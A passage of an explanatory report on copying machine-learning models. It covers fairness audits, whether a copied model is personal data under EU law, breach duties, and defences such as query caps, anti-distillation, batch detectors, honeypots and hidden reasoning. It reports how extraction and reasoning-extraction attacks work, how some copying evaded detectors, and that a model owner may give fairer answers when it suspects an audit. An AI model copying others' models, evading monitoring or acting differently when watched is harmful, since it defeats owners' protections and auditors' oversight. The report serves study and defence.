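where h(X) is the model's decision on applicant X, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and E is the average. If the model approves 70% of one group and 60% of another, and there are no other groups, μ is 0.10.

Some auditors copy the model, then measure the gap in approval rates between groups on the copy. This works only if the copy is very accurate. If it agrees with the original on 95% of applicants in each group, its approval rate for each group could be up to five percentage points too high or too low. If the original approves 70% of one group and 60% of the other, the copy might approve 65% of both and show no gap, or approve 75% and 55% and show a gap of 20 points instead of 10.

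An auditor can also query the lender's model with a random sample of applicants, without copying it. With 1,000 applicants from each group, the estimated gap would usually be within about four points of the truth. Getting within one point would take about 17 times as many. Ajarra and Basu object that this method takes many queries and shows the size of a gap but not which applicants it affects.

Their alternative, the bias probe, learns how the model's decisions compare across people from different groups without trying to learn the rest of the model. The auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers, then estimates the gap between groups and describes where it is largest. In their experiments, several different models fit the answers even when the estimate of the gap was accurate. They also prove that choosing a limited set of such queries to identify the underlying model is computationally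 hard (NP-complete). This result concerns the hardest cases and doesn't guarantee that a formula with four parameters stays secret.

So a lender cannot always refuse an audit by arguing that auditors would have to steal the model. But Ajarra and Basu also find a trade-off between keeping a model confidential and auditing it reliably. The owner may also cheat by giving fairer answers once it suspects an audit. A version of their method still works if the chance of a falsified answer is below one half. A copy trained on falsified answers would not help, because it would reproduce those answers instead of the ones the lender's model normally gives.

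Extraction can also help people find out whether a company trained on their data without permission. Rigaki and Garcia suggest using membership inference for this in *Machine Learning Leaks and Where to Find Them*, and a good copy would let a patients' association test thousands of its members' records offline. A positive result might persuade a regulator to open a case and eventually order the company to delete the model. A negative result wouldn't clear the company, because copying can lose traces of a record.

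The association would then have a model that could do everything a thief's copy could. Its good motive is a reason to judge the copying differently, but that motive would not protect anyone if the copy later leaked.

### Four models compared

The answer depends on what a model does and who ends up holding the copy.

| Copied model | Contributors | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | Little complaint if the training was lawful and the use stays medical | Harmed if an insurer or employer scores them |
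| Credit scoring | Little complaint about the copying itself | May suffer from a copy's errors, or benefit from an audit |
| One person's voice | The speaker has a strong complaint unless she agreed to open use | Listeners may be deceived |
| General chatbot | Rarely a complaint that one person can trace to the copying | Harmed if the copy helps with abuse that the original prevented |

The four-parameter readmission formula doesn't expose anyone whose data went into it, but an insurer can still use it to charge more to an applicant who must disclose two earlier admissions. Her complaint is with the insurer, and with the clinic if it knowingly supplied the formula. She would have the same complaint if the hospital had sold the formula to the insurer.

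Copying a credit model can harm applicants even when the copy is accurate, because it spreads one lender's mistakes. Say two lenders each wrongly reject 10% of people who would repay. If their mistakes are independent, both lenders reject only 1% of these people. If the second lender uses a perfect copy of the first one's model, both reject the same 10%. Real models share some mistakes anyway, so the true increase would be smaller. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier similarly warn that risks grow when many organisations reuse the same few models. In the lending example, a high-fidelity copy does more harm than a low-fidelity one with the same overall accuracy, because it repeats more of the first lender's mistaken rejections.

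With the voice model, the terms of the actor's consent matter as much as whether she gave it. She may have agreed to let the company sell her voice for audiobooks but not for political advertisements, and the company can refuse customers who want those. Someone who holds a copy of the model has promised her nothing, so she has lost the limit she bargained for even if the first use is harmless.

A chatbot may have learned from the writing of millions of people, so one author's text will rarely affect what a copy can do. A copy is more likely to harm the people its holder chooses to study. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* describes how a language model might infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from what that person writes. Someone running a copy on a private server could do this to every member of an online forum, and the chatbot's owner would not be able to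 notice the pattern or close the account. But if a freely available model can do it equally well, those members were exposed before anyone copied the chatbot.

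## Deciding whether a copied model is personal data under EU law

Once an assessor has tested the clinic's copy for traces of the hospital's patients, a lawyer has to decide whether the result makes the copy personal data. Under the GDPR, "any information" counts as personal data if it relates to an individual whom someone has identified or could identify. Whoever decides why and how such data are processed is their controller and owes duties to the people concerned. If the copy counts as personal data, the clinic needs a lawful reason to hold it, and has to keep it secure and answer patients who ask about it. If the copy is anonymous, the clinic owes the hospital's patients none of these duties under the GDPR, however it obtained the copy. The GDPR would still cover the details of each new patient the clinic scored with the copy.

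### A model as coded training data

Hospitals often replace patients' names with codes and store the list matching codes to names separately. The law calls the coded records pseudonymised. Veale and colleagues argued in 2018 that a model open to inversion resembles these records. The model is the coded version of the training records, and any other file about the same people acts as the list. Someone who holds both can recover facts from the training records about people who appear in both. In their account, the argument applies only if these facts are more accurate than guesses about people who were never in the training data. It therefore leaves out most of the inversions that De Cristofaro dismissed, because they work equally well on people outside the training data.

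One organisation need not hold both the model and the key. Veale and colleagues relied for this point on *Breyer*, a 2016 ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU. As Stalla-Bourdillon explains in *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (2025), German federal websites logged their visitors' changing internet addresses, and only the internet providers knew which subscriber had which address. The Court held that the addresses could be personal data for the websites, because the websites had legal channels for getting the names after an attack on the sites.

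Membership inference recovers no facts from a record, so Veale and colleagues made a separate argument for it. They cited *Nowak*, a 2017 ruling in which the Court read "any information" to cover far more than sensitive or private facts. On that reading, the fact that a person's record was in a training set is information about that person, even if they find it trivial.

If they are right, a patient who asked the hospital for her data would probably still not get the model, because handing it over might expose other patients. But the hospital would have to tell her who had received it, or at least what kind of organisation. Each recipient would have to tell patients where the model came from. A recipient that could not contact them might have to publish this information instead, so a clinic that had copied the model would have to reveal that publicly to comply. Holders would also have to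 stop keeping models they no longer needed, and the rights to erasure and objection would apply, with the difficulties already described. If the hospital passed on an invertible model without a lawful ground and someone inverted it, the transfer would probably be a data breach. Veale and colleagues found this "relatively shocking", because trading models had looked safer than trading records.

They did not recommend basing regulation on their own argument, because people's rights would then depend on a security flaw, which they called "disconnected and arbitrary". A model that profiles people harmfully may have no such flaw, in which case the argument would not protect them. A patient or regulator also usually needs the second file to prove that a model leaks, and will rarely have it. The hospital has its patients' records, but it may not want to find a leak.

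### The case for treating models as anonymous

*Governing machine learning models*, a reply to that paper, argues that even a vulnerable model is not personal data. The hospital can find, correct or delete a patient's row in a database, but a model's weights record correlations across all the rows, and nobody can identify which weights belong to a particular patient. An attack might leak personal data, but in this account the leak does not make the model itself personal data.

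The reply also argues that the attacks are unlawful. The Court disregards ways of identifying people that the law forbids, so a model that could identify someone only through an unlawful attack would remain anonymous. The authors would still apply data protection law to the training data and the hospital's security, but leave the rest to other areas of law.

The first argument works for the four-parameter formula but not for models that store training examples, and it is hard to defend for a language model that completes a patient's record word for word. Such a model has no row for the patient, but a prompt can retrieve what the row contained. Her data is still in the model, and the missing row makes it hard to delete.

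Treating records as anonymous because re-identifying people from them is illegal would exempt too much data. A stranger who re-identifies people's health records will usually break data protection law, so almost any coded data set would become anonymous as soon as it left the hospital. Some attacks are also lawful, such as a patient's test of whether her own record was in the training data.

### The authorities' opinion on AI models

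The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the GDPR. Its opinions guide those authorities but do not bind the courts. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish authority requested, the EDPB concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous, so the authorities have to decide case by case.

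For a model to be anonymous, two likelihoods must be "insignificant" for every person in the training data: that someone extracts that person's data directly from the model, and that someone obtains it through queries, on purpose or by accident. Both estimates must account for all the means that the controller or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The EDPB gives no percentage for "insignificant". It rejects the argument that a model is anonymous because it contains no rows of training data, since information can relate to a person even when it is encoded in a form that hides the connection.

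Rounded answers and query limits do not protect the data from someone who has the model's parameters, so the EDPB wants an assessment of anonymity to consider direct access to the model and its unintended reuse or disclosure, as well as queries. A hospital that called its model anonymous only because outsiders could not access the parameters would have skipped part of that assessment.

The EDPB also lists attacks that a controller might test: attribute and membership inference, exfiltration, regurgitation of training data, model inversion and reconstruction. It does not explain "exfiltration", which security engineers use to mean taking data or files out of a system without permission. A successful defence against one attack is evidence only of resistance to that attack.

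How much testing the authorities expect depends on who can access the model. They may expect less for a model that only employees can use than for a public one. The hospital's paid interface falls between the two. If the clinic posted its copy online, the copy would need the more demanding assessment for public models.

The controller has to document all this. If an authority cannot confirm from the documents that the hospital took effective measures, it can find that the hospital failed to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a record. This eases the problem of proof that worried Veale and colleagues, because the patient no longer has to find the leak herself.

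A model designed to provide information about a particular person cannot be anonymous, so it needs no leak test. The EDPB's example is a generative model trained on recordings of a person's voice to mimic it. The EDPB does not discuss copies of such models, but a copy that still mimics the person's voice fits the description equally well.

If a company unlawfully uses people's data to train a model and then makes the model anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that the earlier violation does not affect later use. Stalla-Bourdillon calls this position "probably the most contentious part" of the EDPB's opinion. By the same reasoning, a copy that contains no personal data would fall outside the GDPR even if the original was trained illegally. The FTC's deletion orders, by contrast, do not depend on a leak.

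If personal data remain in the model, a later user should check how it was developed. Suppose the insurer buys a leaky copy from the clinic. The authorities would ask whether the insurer had checked that the model was not developed by unlawfully processing personal data, and they would expect a more thorough check for riskier uses. An insurer that never asked where the clinic got its training answers would have trouble showing that it had checked.

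### Personal for one holder and anonymous for another

Veale and colleagues took it as settled that pseudonymised data remain personal data. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that whether pseudonymised data are personal data depends on who holds them.

*European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board*, decided by the Court of Justice of the EU in 2025, began with the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. It sent 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, each with a random 33-digit code that only the agency could match to a name. Several people complained that the agency had not told them Deloitte would receive their comments.

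The Court decided three points, which it summarised in a press release, the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept* (2025):

- A comment that expresses someone's opinion relates to that person, so the data protection supervisor did not also have to analyse its purpose or effects.
- Pseudonymised data are not personal data in every case and for every holder. Depending on the circumstances, coding can prevent a recipient from identifying anyone.
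- The duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on what the original controller could identify when it collected them. What the recipient can identify makes no difference to that duty.

It then sent the case back to the lower court. The ruling concerned the data protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data in essentially the same way.

Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, describes the ruling as the defeat of the "absolutist" view that data are personal for everybody if anyone can identify the person. Under the Court's approach, a recipient can treat the data as anonymous if the risk of identification is insignificant, either because the law prohibits identification or because it is impossible in practice. But if the recipient may pass the data to others who have reasonable means of identifying people, the data are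 personal.

The ruling weakens the 2018 analogy but does not invalidate it. A model that resembles pseudonymised records could be personal data for the hospital, which has the patients' files, but anonymous for a buyer with no realistic way of using it to learn about any patient. Under the third point, if the hospital's model contains personal data and the hospital plans to license it, the hospital should tell patients about the buyers even if the buyers cannot identify anyone, though it cannot tell them about a copier it does not know about.

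The Court had little reason to consider thieves, since the agency chose to send Deloitte the comments. Shortly before the ruling, Stalla-Bourdillon criticised the Court's earlier cases for the same omission. In those cases, the Court considered the recipients and uses that the parties expected, but did not expressly consider attackers. The clinic that copied the hospital's model was a customer, but the hospital never meant it to have a copy.

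### The draft guidelines of July 2026

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) propose a procedure for applying the Court's approach. The EDPB adopted them on 7 July 2026 as a draft for public consultation, so an assessor should check whether a final version has replaced them. They concern data in general and mention AI models only in passing. Applying them to a copied model is therefore an inference, but a reasonable one, because the EDPB tells authorities in its opinion on AI models to use its most recent anonymisation guidance.

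Under the draft, an assessor asks, for each relevant holder, whether the information relates to a person and whether that holder can identify the person. In an EDPB example close to the running case, a hospital sends extracts from patient records to a research institute. The institute decides for itself what to do with them, so the assessor considers the institute's own ability to identify patients. A contractor that works only on the hospital's instructions would have to treat the data as the hospital does.

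The assessment can include malicious holders too. The EDPB lists rogue employees, unethical companies and cybercriminals among those who might receive data, although not all of them are relevant in every case. It also warns against assuming that nobody would bother to identify anyone, since motives change and people can identify someone by accident.

The EDPB agrees with the reply to Veale and colleagues that illegality matters, but only presumes that people generally obey the law. An assessor can therefore usually ignore illegal means. The presumption fails if there is enough evidence of a concrete risk, such as evidence that nobody enforces the prohibition, that people gain from breaking it, or that others have already broken it in similar situations.

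The EDPB gives a contractual ban less weight than a legal prohibition, even if the ban is binding, because the parties may change or ignore it. Contract terms can only supplement technical measures. If the hospital argued that its model was anonymous because its terms of service forbade customers to copy it or test it for training records, it would also need to point to technical measures.

#### General patterns and individual traces

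The draft also deals with inferences about the population. A bank's anonymised loan records may show that people with certain characteristics often fail to repay. If the bank uses that pattern to predict that a new applicant will default, the prediction is personal data about the applicant. The prediction does not make the old records personal data, because the pattern is about people in general.

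The EDPB suggests telling such a pattern from a trace of one person by comparing two versions of the data, one with her record and one without it. An inference about her depends on her record if it works only with the first version, and comes from the population if it works equally well with both. The hospital's leak test makes nearly the same comparison when it trains reference copies with and without each patient's record, so its results are directly useful to the lawyer.

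An inference makes data personal only if it is reliable enough for someone to single a person out and treat her differently. In one of the EDPB's examples, a technique correctly infers one employee's salary, but its user cannot tell which employee it got right, so the technique does not make the data personal. A technique that reliably exposes one person is enough, even if it fails on everyone else. The EDPB would then treat the whole data set as containing personal data unless the holder can handle the affected part separately, which is rarely possible with a model's weights.

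### The hospital's model and the clinic's copy

The hospital and the clinic each decide what their own model is for, so the hospital's original and the clinic's copy need separate assessments, and the results may differ.

Removing one woman's record would leave the four-parameter formula practically unchanged, so the formula does not relate to her and is anonymous for everyone, including the hospital and the clinic. Her score is personal data, and so is the number of earlier admissions an insurer could calculate from it, but neither makes the formula personal data.

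**A leaky neural network.** Suppose the hospital's model is a neural network, and the leak test flags 6% of the patients whose records trained it and 1% of those whose records did not. The clinic's copy gives the same result. Whether this identifies anyone depends partly on the list of people that the holder starts with:

| Holder of the copy | People on its list | In the training data | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
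|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 5,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Insurer | 200,000 | 1,000 | 60 | 1,990 | 3% |

A flag raises the chance that a patient was in the data from 20% to 60% for the clinic, but only from 0.5% to 3% for the insurer, where nearly every flag is wrong. The EDPB sets no threshold, so a lawyer could argue about either figure, but the case that the copied model is personal data is much stronger against the clinic. The clinic also has the similar patient records that a good membership attack needs.

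These averages can hide a much higher risk to an individual patient. If the test is right about a woman with a rare disease in 95 out of 100 reference copies, someone who trains similar comparison models can learn both that she was in the data and that the result is reliable. The likelihood of identifying her is then not insignificant, so the copy contains personal data for any holder who can realistically do this.

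If the clinic says it does not intend to test anyone, that carries little weight under the draft guidelines. The fact that testing would be illegal does help the clinic, unless there is evidence that it, or someone it is likely to give the copy to, would ignore the law. Copying the model in breach of the hospital's terms is weak evidence of that, since breaking a contract is not the same as breaking a statute. Offering to sell the copy to companies that want to check applicants' medical histories would be much stronger evidence.

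The possible results of the two leak tests lead to different positions:

| Result | Hospital's original | Clinic's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Neither reveals anyone | Probably anonymous, if the tests were thorough | Probably anonymous |
| Only the original reveals someone | Personal data for the hospital, which has the patients' records | Probably anonymous as far as the hospital's patients are concerned |
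| Both reveal someone | Personal data for the hospital | Personal data for the clinic if it, or a likely recipient, can use the leak |
| Only the copy reveals someone | Needs a new test with direct access to the parameters | As in the row above, once the assessor has ruled out the clinic's own records as the source |

The copy may also be personal data because of the clinic's own patients. If the clinic used real patients' details as queries and the copy memorised some of them, the clinic can easily identify those people from its files. It would owe them duties even if the copy revealed nothing about the hospital's patients. The clinic would also have needed a lawful ground for using the details to build a product and for sending those details to the hospital for that purpose. Removing names might not make the details anonymous to the hospital, which could recognise patients it had treated.

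If the copy contains data about the hospital's patients, the clinic needs a lawful ground for holding it and, because these are health data, must also meet one of the GDPR's narrower exceptions. The clinic will struggle to establish either if it took the model against the hospital's wishes and told no patients. The hospital's patients could then complain about the clinic to a data protection authority, whether or not the hospital acts.

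### When the hospital has to report a breach

Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a security breach that leads to the loss, alteration or unauthorised disclosure of personal data, or to unauthorised access to it. Article 33 requires the controller to notify the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. Article 34 requires the controller to tell the people affected as well if the risk is high.

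Losing a model is therefore not automatically a notifiable breach. If the clinic extracts the four-parameter formula, the hospital has lost a trade secret but no personal data. The hospital should record its reasoning in case the authority asks.

According to the EDPB, a security incident can also undo an earlier finding of anonymity, especially if the finding relied on keeping some information confidential and the incident makes it possible to identify people. The organisation then has to work out whether it must notify anyone. The hospital might have concluded that its network was anonymous for customers because they saw only labels and could send only 100 queries a day. A good copy removes both restrictions, so the hospital has to repeat the assessment for someone who can query the copy without limit and inspect its parameters.

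What it finds determines what it has to do:

1. If the hospital's logged answers contain passages from patients' records, those passages have already reached the clinic. The hospital should treat this as a disclosure of personal data without waiting for a test of the copy.
2. If an insider leaked the model file and the original contains personal data, the hospital has lost control of those data. It should assess what the recipient, and anyone who might get the file next, could learn from it.
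3. If the clinic built its copy from queries and the copy reveals who was in the training data, the hospital has good reason to notify. Its lawyers could argue that nothing breached its security, because the clinic used an account it had paid for. But the interface still disclosed information about patients to someone with no right to it.
4. If a thorough test finds no trace of any patient in the answers or the copy, the hospital probably has nothing to notify about its training data.

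In the third case, the hospital may not know at first whether the copy leaks. Separate EDPB guidance on breaches treats a controller as aware of a breach once it is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Finding 20,000 suspicious queries does not by itself provide that certainty, but the hospital has to investigate promptly and cannot postpone the 72-hour notification deadline by putting off the test.

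Whether to tell the patients depends on what the copy reveals about them. If it reveals whose records were in the training set, the risk is more likely to be high when those records all came from a psychiatric ward or an HIV clinic than when they came from across a general hospital. If only a few patients are badly exposed, the hospital can contact only those patients, without alarming everyone else whose record it used.

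If the clinic's copy contains personal data and someone later steals it from the clinic, the clinic is the controller that has to notify the breach.

### The proposal to change the definition

The European Commission wants to add a version of the Court's approach to the GDPR through the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. The National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026) reproduces the proposed text. Under that text, information would not be personal data for a holder that could not identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. The information would not become personal data for that holder "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person.

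The second rule could matter a good deal for copied models. Suppose the clinic cannot identify anyone from its copy but is likely to sell it to a company that can. As the EDPB reads the Court's ruling, the copy is personal data for the clinic too. Under the Commission's text, the clinic could treat the copy as anonymous until the sale, and perhaps during it.

In February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, objected that the proposal would narrow the definition of personal data further than the Court had. In its National Law Review article, the law firm Squire Patton Boggs considers the Commission's general approach faithful to the Court's rulings, but accepts that the sentence about later recipients could cause uncertainty and might harm data protection.

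On 21 October 2026, the member states' governments announced their negotiating position in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the GDPR's existing definition of personal data instead of adopting the Commission's, and added text on pseudonymisation, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council still had to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament and the Commission, so the existing definition continued to apply. The package would also change how organisations report data incidents, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), so the hospital should check the notification rules in force on the date of any incident.

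### Claims that belong to the hospital

The hospital's own legal claims do not depend on whether the model contains personal data. EU trade secrets law protects information that is secret and commercially valuable because it is secret, provided its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The four-parameter formula could therefore qualify even though it reveals nothing about any patient, and a neural network containing patients' data might not if the hospital had left it on a public server.

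Trade secrets law generally allows people to study and test a product they have lawfully obtained, unless a valid contract restricts them. The hospital's terms of service therefore matter far more for a trade secrets claim than for anonymity. A clause that forbids customers to train models on the answers may determine whether the clinic acted unlawfully towards the hospital, and breaking it can also give the hospital a claim for breach of contract. The hospital can settle either claim for money, but the settlement cannot waive the patients' rights under the GDPR.

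The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, imposes a duty on the hospital instead of giving it a claim. For systems the Act classes as high-risk, Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to "confidentiality attacks". The Act does not define the term, which could cover attempts to get at either the model or its training data. If the readmission model is high-risk and the relevant rules applied at the time, a regulator could ask what the hospital had done to prevent the copying, even if no patient's data had leaked and no patient had proved harm. Suing the clinic would not be a sufficient answer.

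## Choosing protections for the model and for the people

The hospital could have made the model harder to copy before the clinic began. Most such measures work at the query interface, and companies adopt them mainly to protect their models. Some also protect the people in the training data, but only until someone copies the model or leaks its file.

### Returning less detail

The hospital could return only a label, or round the probability to the nearest 10%. Either change slows copying but doesn't stop it. Even with labels alone, the attack on logistic regressions needed about 2,050 queries on average, and the clinic sent 20,000.

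How well returning only labels protects patients depends on how strongly the model has memorised them. The hospital's network gives the 34-year-old woman a 3% chance of readmission and similar patients 60%. Labels hide both figures but still show the contrast, because she gets "not readmitted" and the others get "readmitted". If the others were at 30%, everyone would get the same label and the trace of her record would disappear. Labels therefore tend to hide small traces better than large ones, and the patients with large traces are the most at risk.

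Labels alone are less useful to clinics than probabilities. A clinic that can phone only 50 of its 200 discharged patients wants to start with those most likely to return, but with only labels it can't rank a patient with a 45% risk above one with a 4% risk. Rounding the probabilities to the nearest 10% preserves most of the ranking, so it is the better choice for a medical service.

### Limiting queries and checking who sends them

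With a cap of 100 queries a day, the clinic would have needed 200 days to send its 20,000 queries. The cap would also slow a direct attack on a patient, since early label-only membership tests took about 10,000 queries per person. But no usable cap protects a formula that can be worked out from four queries, and a large clinic with 150 discharges a day would reach the cap in ordinary use.

A cap works better if it reflects the customer's size. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise AI companies to compare usage with the type of subscription, and to look out for new accounts that immediately run at the maximum. The hospital can likewise compare a clinic's queries with its discharges. A clinic that discharges 2,000 patients a year has no obvious need for 20,000 predictions, and the hospital can notice this by counting queries, without reading anyone's details.

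Limits that start only after a detector flags an account may come too late. *Let Them Steal* describes tests in which copies were trained on 500 GPT-4.1 answers about medicine, finance or law. On average, the copies agreed with the original on 44.0% of test questions without a defence, and on 43.6% with rate limits on accounts flagged by an older detector called PRADA.

A cap per account also fails if one customer can open many accounts, which is one reason for identity checks. Anthropic has tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes it says copiers exploited most. Checks like these would not have stopped the clinic, which was a real customer using its own name, but they let the hospital identify whom to sue.

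Identity checks on customers can help patients indirectly. Nobody could test anonymously whether a named woman was in the training data, and the hospital could refuse to sell predictions to an insurer. But customers have to hand over documents, some honest customers will lack the right ones, and the hospital has to protect another collection of personal data.

### Altering answers to spoil a copy

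A provider can also use anti-distillation, which changes the model's answers so that they still make sense to a reader but are bad for training a copy. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) steers the original model away from words that would help a stand-in copy learn. DOGe retrains the part of the model that chooses words, with the same aim. Trace Rewriting uses a language model to rewrite the whole answer before the customer gets it.

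The October 2026 benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues covers ten defences against language-model extraction: these three, three detectors of suspicious queries, and the watermarks and fingerprint that had mostly failed to identify copies. For these tests, the original was the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the copy started as the 7-billion-parameter version. The copier could use 1,000 queries. For each combination of attack and anti-distillation method, the researchers trained one copy on normal answers and another on altered answers to the same queries.

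They tried the defences against three of their six attacks: plain SeqKD, QEDKS with its expanded questions, and SODA, which teaches the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own. The last three columns give the change in the copy's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Attack | Accuracy with normal answers | ADS | DOGe | Trace Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | 57.62% | −0.83 | −1.07 | −0.34 |
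| QEDKS | 63.34% | −3.51 | +0.43 | −0.78 |
| SODA | 57.68% | +0.58 | −0.20 | −0.59 |

Only Trace Rewriting made the copy worse in all three cases, each time by less than one point. ADS had the largest single effect, against QEDKS, but the SODA copy did slightly better with ADS than without it. Differences of half a point could easily be chance. But the copy had much of its ability before the copying, so a one-point drop may be a larger share of what the copying added than of the total score.

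The benchmark measures how altered answers affect copies but doesn't settle how they affect customers. In the tests with GPT-4.1, a simpler method that adds noise to the output lowered the copy's average agreement with the original from 44.0% to 42.6% and reduced accuracy for ordinary users by 2.1%. On one set of financial questions, agreement rose from 28.4% to 33.7% when noise was added.

The three US agencies recommend "subtly" altering answers only for suspected copiers, which would spare most customers. They also report that the accused companies check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures. For the hospital, even targeted alteration is a bad idea. If the suspicion is wrong, a ward receives a less accurate prediction about a real patient and cannot tell. Even if the suspicion is right, the copy may give worse predictions for the copier's own patients.

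Altered answers protect the owner's investment. None of these tests measured whether they also carry less information about the people in the training data.

### Detecting suspicious traffic

A single query from a copier usually looks normal, so *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector*, from June 2026, examines queries in batches. A program first turns each query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares a new batch with past queries from ordinary customers, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

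MMD² = (average similarity within the new batch) + (average similarity within the old one) − 2 × (average similarity between the two).

Suppose ordinary queries have an average similarity of 0.3 to one another. If the new batch is ordinary too, the result is 0.3 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.3 = 0. A copier who sends many variations on a few themes might produce a batch whose queries have an average similarity of 0.6 to one another and 0.25 to ordinary queries, which gives 0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.25 = 0.4. The operator can set the threshold without any examples of attacks, by comparing ordinary batches with one another many times and picking a value that only 5% of those comparisons exceed.

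The researchers tested batches of 1,500 queries, using fourteen pairings of attack queries with ordinary ones. The detector flagged the following shares of batches:

| Copier's share of the batch | Batches flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25%, 50% or 100% | 100% |

These results are useful because the rate of false alarms is low. If a service receives 1,000 batches and one comes from a copier, the operator can expect about three false alarms and one real one. When the copier's share of a batch was only 5%, a rival method caught more of the batches (70.5%), but it also flagged 14.2% of ordinary batches, so the operator would have to investigate about 142 innocent ones. Most of the "ordinary" queries came from research collections, such as film reviews and reading-comprehension questions, and real customers' queries are probably more varied.

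The October benchmark, which shares two researchers with the detector study, gave the same method a much harder test. It used batches of 50 queries, with 20 batches for each attack:

| Detector | QEDKS batches flagged | SeqKD batches flagged | Ordinary batches flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| SEAT | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 0 of 4 |
| PRADA | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 1 of 4 |

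QEDKS generates its questions from templates and follow-ups, so they have a recognisable pattern. Four fifths of SeqKD's pool was requests that real people had typed into chatbots, which left little to detect. The smaller batches probably made detection harder too. Liu, Zhao and colleagues had only four ordinary batches for measuring false alarms, which is far too few. A detector that wrongly flagged a quarter of ordinary batches would still have a 32% chance of flagging none of the four.

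If the clinic's 20,000 descriptions came from its real patients, a detector that checks only the content of queries would probably have missed them. Companies also look at how accounts behave. Anthropic says it has built tools to recognise coordinated accounts, and that the accounts it attributes to DeepSeek had synchronised traffic and shared payment methods. It passes technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, as the US agencies recommend.

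OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes a similar combination of safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese report on the announcement, OpenAI removes whole networks of accounts at once and bans thousands or tens of thousands in a week. Removing a network is quicker than judging each account, but it may also cut off honest customers, because resellers mix those customers' requests with the copiers'.

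Detection can protect patients if the operator looks for attacks on individuals. Someone testing whether one woman was in the training data might send many slightly different versions of her record, and the operator could train a detector to recognise that pattern. But a detector tuned to find large-scale copying may miss an attack on a single patient, which is small by comparison.

### A honeypot of obsolete facts

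In computer security, a honeypot is a decoy that wastes an attacker's time. *Let Them Steal* applies the idea to language models with a system called Knowledge Trap. The system stores 1,500 facts for each field the paper tested in detail, all of them true but useless for the copier's purpose. One medical topic is humoral pathology, the old theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids.

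The system gives each query a suspicion score, which rises with the length of the question, with words such as "define" and "explain", and with the number of queries in the session. If the score is above 0.6, the system adds a sentence mentioning one of the obsolete topics to its normal answer. A copier whose software picks its next questions from the previous answers will ask about that topic, and the reply will mention more obsolete topics. In the medical test with 200 queries, the system detected the copier at the fifth query, and about 90% of the queries after that went to the honeypot.

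With 500 queries, the trap lowered average agreement between copy and original from 44.0% to 37.8%. On one set of medical exam questions, it lowered agreement from 62.3% to 54.1%. The trap eventually becomes less effective as the query budget grows. In the medical tests, it lowered agreement by 11.3 points at 1,000 queries but by only 8.1 at 2,000.

The trap depends on influencing which questions the copier asks. The reduction on the medical exam questions was about 4 points when the copier chose from an existing pool of questions, and close to zero when the copier's questions were fixed in advance. The reduction also shrank when the system could not link a copier's sessions to one another.

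The honeypot flagged none of 8,242 ordinary queries, but these were benchmark questions, not conversations with customers. At a stricter threshold of 0.4, it flagged 4.2% of them. Among heavy but legitimate users, who send many long or technical questions, the 95th percentile of scores was 0.57, uncomfortably close to the usual threshold of 0.6. A medical student could well write such questions and, if flagged, would still get a correct answer, but with a reference to a long-abandoned medical theory added at the end.

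Knowledge Trap helps only the model's owner, because the original model still contains any records it has memorised. It also works only with text answers, so the hospital could not use it on a model that returns a probability.

### Hiding a model's reasoning

OpenAI's newer safeguards are meant to stop people from getting its models to repeat the reasoning that it hides from customers. O'Shei describes two. One scans for hidden reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools. The other applies when a customer edits an earlier message, and discards the reasoning that came after it.

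In OpenAI's internal tests, attacks that sought the reasoning behind earlier prompts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current request, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%, according to DoNews' *OpenAI发布对抗性蒸馏防御措施，推理链提取成功率大幅下降* (2026), an automatically generated Chinese news brief. The tests used six attack models, so the figures measure resistance to the methods those models tried. The people behind the July campaign got in through a flaw, and testing known methods may not predict the next flaw.

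O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise AI agents that work on their own. The reasoning is not always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent is going wrong, and without it mistakes can go unnoticed for longer. A person who wants to know why a model turned down her application also needs it. OpenAI replies that copied reasoning could spread skills such as hacking to models without safeguards. That risk concerns the public at large, but the people whose data trained the model gain little whether the reasoning is hidden or shown, unless it repeats something about them.

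### Where the protections conflict

#### Monitoring and the privacy of users

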